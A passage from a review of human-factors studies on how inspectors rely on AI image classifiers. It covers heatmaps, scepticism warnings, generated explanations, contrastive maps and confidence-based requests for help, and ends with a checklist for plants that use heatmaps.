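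One group saw no example predictions beforehand. Three groups each saw two confident examples, two unconfident ones, or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture can greatly change the prediction and the heatmap.

Learning about these limits did not make people warier. Average trust in individual predictions was about 73 out of 100 in the fifth group and 67 in the group without examples. The fairest test of the warning is to compare the fifth group with the group that saw the same kinds of example without a warning, and trust did not differ significantly between them. Whether the examples were confident or unconfident also made no difference.

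Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between people's ratings and benchmarks such as the share of correct predictions among the cases they saw. On average, the set of cases accounted for about 31% of the variation in this distance, and the introduction added only about 3%. They conclude that experience with individual cases matters more than information given in advance.

The calibration measure may exaggerate this difference. If everyone gave a rating of 70 regardless of what they saw, people whose 15 cases included 70% correct predictions would be perfectly calibrated, and people whose cases included 50% would be 20 points off. In the raw trust ratings, the cases accounted for about 6% of the variation and the introduction added about 5%.

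Calibration did not measurably improve over the 15 cases. Participants also never had to accept or reject a diagnosis, so the experiment does not show whether any introduction would prevent errors. The session took 34 minutes on average, including the questionnaires, so a plant could have time for such an introduction, but there is little reason in this study to expect fewer mistakes.

### Asking users to be sceptical

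Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, measured people's decisions but did not show them heatmaps. The 131 participants sorted 216 images into two categories, first alone and then, in a later session, with advice from a supposed AI. Some sorted geometric shapes, and others distinguished real photographs from AI-generated ones.

All participants learned that the AI was good at the task but made some errors. One group also read that these errors can be obvious to people, that intuition is a useful guide to the less obvious ones, and that participants should remain cautious.

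| | Neutral instructions | Told to be sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 85.9% | 85.1% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 46.0% | 44.2% |
| Correct decisions | 79.4% | 79.2% |

With only two possible answers, accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice both give a correct decision, so the last row can be calculated from the counts behind the first two. Accepting all the advice would have made 79.7% of decisions correct.

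The researchers' main analysis also takes account of how well each person did alone. It uses d′, a measure of how well someone separates two categories. For the photographs, it would be:

d′ = z(share of fake pictures called fake) − z(share of real pictures called fake)

The function z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A person who labels 84% of the fake pictures and 16% of the real ones as fake has a d′ of 1 − (−1) = 2, and someone who guesses has a d′ of 0. Correct advice raised d′ by 1.5 with neutral instructions and by 1.4 with sceptical ones, a small but credible difference. Wrong advice lowered d′ by 0.68 with neutral instructions and by 0.64 with sceptical ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Asking for scepticism therefore slightly increased underreliance without clearly reducing overreliance.

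The advice also got worse halfway through, falling from about 90% correct to 75%, 60% and then 45% in successive blocks of 24 images before recovering. Participants' trust ratings did not clearly fall until after the 45% block. A plant should not count on its inspectors to notice when a classifier becomes moderately less accurate.

Peters and Scharlau mention another study, on a language model, in which a disclaimer that stayed on screen throughout did reduce overreliance. A permanent reminder might therefore work better than an instruction at the start of a shift.

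### Generated text beside a heatmap

A heatmap directs inspectors to a region of the image but doesn't describe what to look for there. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) used a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to write explanations of seven charts and heatmaps, giving it each picture and background information about the task. Each of their 128 online participants saw all seven pictures both with and without the text.

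On a five-point scale, average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 with the text, and trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Neither rating measures decision accuracy. Participants did not have to judge whether a prediction was right, so it is unclear whether the higher trust was justified.

Only one of the pictures was a heatmap on a photograph, which showed a circuit board from the Siemens task. It had the largest gain in perceived understanding, 0.53 points. The text advised readers to check the yellow area for a missing, incorrect, misaligned or faulty component. It also reported how much heatmaps had improved inspectors' accuracy in the original study. That information alone could make readers trust the prediction more, even if they understood the heatmap no better.

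A statistical analysis linked almost all of the rise in trust to the rise in perceived understanding. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that this could mean either that the text helped people understand the pictures or that it sounded logical enough to create an illusion of understanding.

Text could make a misplaced highlight more harmful by giving the inspector a written reason to examine an intact connector. Truss and colleagues cite research in which people learned faulty strategies from wrong explanations, even when the advice itself was correct, and kept using those strategies afterwards.

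The circuit-board text is about 200 words long and takes most of a minute to read. Participants spent only about 5% longer on pages with text, a difference that could be due to chance, so many of them may have skimmed it. An inspector with ten seconds per board could only skim it, so such text is probably more useful for training new inspectors than during inspection.

### Maps of why the classifier did not choose another label

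An inspector may want to know why a classifier labelled a mark "stain" and not "crack". Annamalai and RamaParvathy (2026), in *SACX*, extend Grad-CAM to answer such questions with three maps. Grad-CAM sets negative values in its weighted sum of channels to zero, but SACX keeps them for the label that the classifier did not choose. If G_a is the sum for the chosen label a and G_b the sum for the alternative b, the first two maps are:

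evidence for a = max(0, G_a)

evidence against b = max(0, −G_b)

The third map marks places where features of b are missing. The software compares each patch with stored features typical of b and calculates how far the similarity falls below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.6, a patch with a similarity of 0.2 to a typical crack gets a value of 0.4, and a patch with a similarity of 0.7 gets 0. The software then multiplies these values by the evidence for a, so the map mainly shows regions that affected the choice.

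Annamalai and RamaParvathy asked 45 people whether a missing-evidence map or an ordinary Grad-CAM map for the alternative label better showed where an image lacked that label's features. On average, they chose the missing-evidence map in 63.9% of cases. The question favoured the missing-evidence map, because Grad-CAM marks evidence that is present. The experiment did not test whether the map helps people notice a wrong label.

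A missing-evidence map may be more useful for telling known defects apart than for finding missed ones. When a fault is missed, it would help to know why the classifier did not choose "defective", but almost every part of a board lacks the features of a crack, whether or not the board is cracked.

The computer tests of SACX warn engineers that a rise in score may not depend on the places a map marks. Annamalai and RamaParvathy inserted typical features of the alternative label at the places marked by the third map and measured how much that label's score rose. Blank, random, shuffled and inverted maps did about as well, because inserting the features raised the score almost wherever they went. Only a stricter test, which compared inserting features at the map's highest-ranked places with inserting them at random places, showed that the map's locations mattered. In bird photographs, the score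 rose by 0.41 more at the highest-ranked places.

### A classifier that asks for help

A system can also flag the labels that most need a person's attention. Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* with 16 engineers and scientists at HRL Laboratories, in two rounds of eight. The participants worked with two classifiers. Each classifier labelled 50 pictures of everyday things such as cats and trucks, and was right 80% of the time. Before each label, the screen showed whether the classifier needed help, and the participant had five seconds to decide whether to take over.

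One classifier used the probability of its chosen label as its confidence, although this is often high for wrong labels too. The other used an additional network, trained to output 1 for correct labels and 0 for wrong ones. These are the averages from the first round:

| | Label probability | Trained self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier errors left uncorrected | 4.75 | 2.37 |
| Unnecessary takeovers | 9.37 | 4.1 |
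| Team accuracy | 90% | 95% |

Each classifier made about ten errors, so participants stepped in on about five of the first classifier's errors and nearly eight of the second's. Better requests for help reduced both overreliance and underreliance. A general instruction to be sceptical could not do this, because it applies equally to right and wrong verdicts. The second round gave similar results. Trust also rose, by about 34% in the first round and 52% in the second.

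The pictures were easy, so participants who took over could usually supply the right label, whereas an inspector may still miss a hairline crack after the classifier asks for help. The experiment also had no heatmaps and no comparison condition without requests for help. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, a confidence message that appeared when the AI was unsure made no significant difference.

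In the first round, the classifier asked for help when its confidence was below a threshold that started at 50%. The threshold fell by five points whenever a participant ignored a request and rose by five whenever they took over without being asked. On a busy line, an inspector might ignore three requests to save time, which would lower the threshold to 35% and lead to fewer requests about doubtful boards. It would probably be safer for engineers to set the threshold from measured error rates.

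Warmsley and colleagues point out that no known method guarantees accurate self-assessment, especially in new situations. A classifier may therefore assign high confidence to a wrong answer about a kind of defect it has never seen, and not refer the case to the operator.

### Screens for trays and conveyors

The 2026 framework *Human-Centered Explainability for Industrial Inspection* distinguishes periodic inspection of trays from continuous monitoring of a conveyor line. It draws on Kansei engineering, a design method that starts from the feelings a product should evoke in its users. The framework classifies inspection tasks by pace and risk, and adjusts how detailed the explanation is to the system's uncertainty and the operation's hazards.

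Two prototype screens show how the framework could work in practice, and the framework includes a plan for evaluating them. The prototypes show that engineers can build such screens, but not that the screens help operators make better decisions.

The distinction between trays and conveyors seems useful for choosing among the other remedies. An inspector with a tray may have time to decide first and then reconsider, but a part on a conveyor may be gone by then. Giving less explanation when the system is confident is risky, however, because confident verdicts can be wrong, as one was in the experiment by Rainey and colleagues.

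### A checklist for a plant

A plant that plans to use heatmaps can take five precautions, some with more direct support than others.

1. Test inspectors with misplaced highlights. This rests on the second chocolate experiment, in which such highlights nearly doubled the share of missed fractures. Engineers can take boards with known faults, move the highlight to an intact spot and compare misses with and without it. Detecting an effect of that size takes about 60 decisions in each condition, or more if a few inspectors make them all.

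2. Keep the raw image visible, so that the overlay cannot hide a defect. This is an inference. Buntz's article on Sandia's side-by-side display does not compare it with an overlay alone.

3. Use the same colour scale for every image, so that red means the same on every board. This is an inference from the arithmetic of colour scaling.

4. Log overrides by type of classifier error. Results for missed defects, false alarms and correct verdicts should be separate, because overall accuracy can hide opposite changes, as it did for the radiologists tested by Senoner and colleagues. The plant has to test a sample of boards to identify the errors. That such a log will reduce errors is an inference.

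5. Audit faithfulness offline, and include random and shuffled maps as controls. This rests on computer tests. Jia and colleagues found Grad-CAM no better than random order for two wafer classifiers, and Annamalai and RamaParvathy found that meaningless maps can match a real one on a badly chosen test. It is an inference that inspectors will make better decisions with a heatmap that passes.
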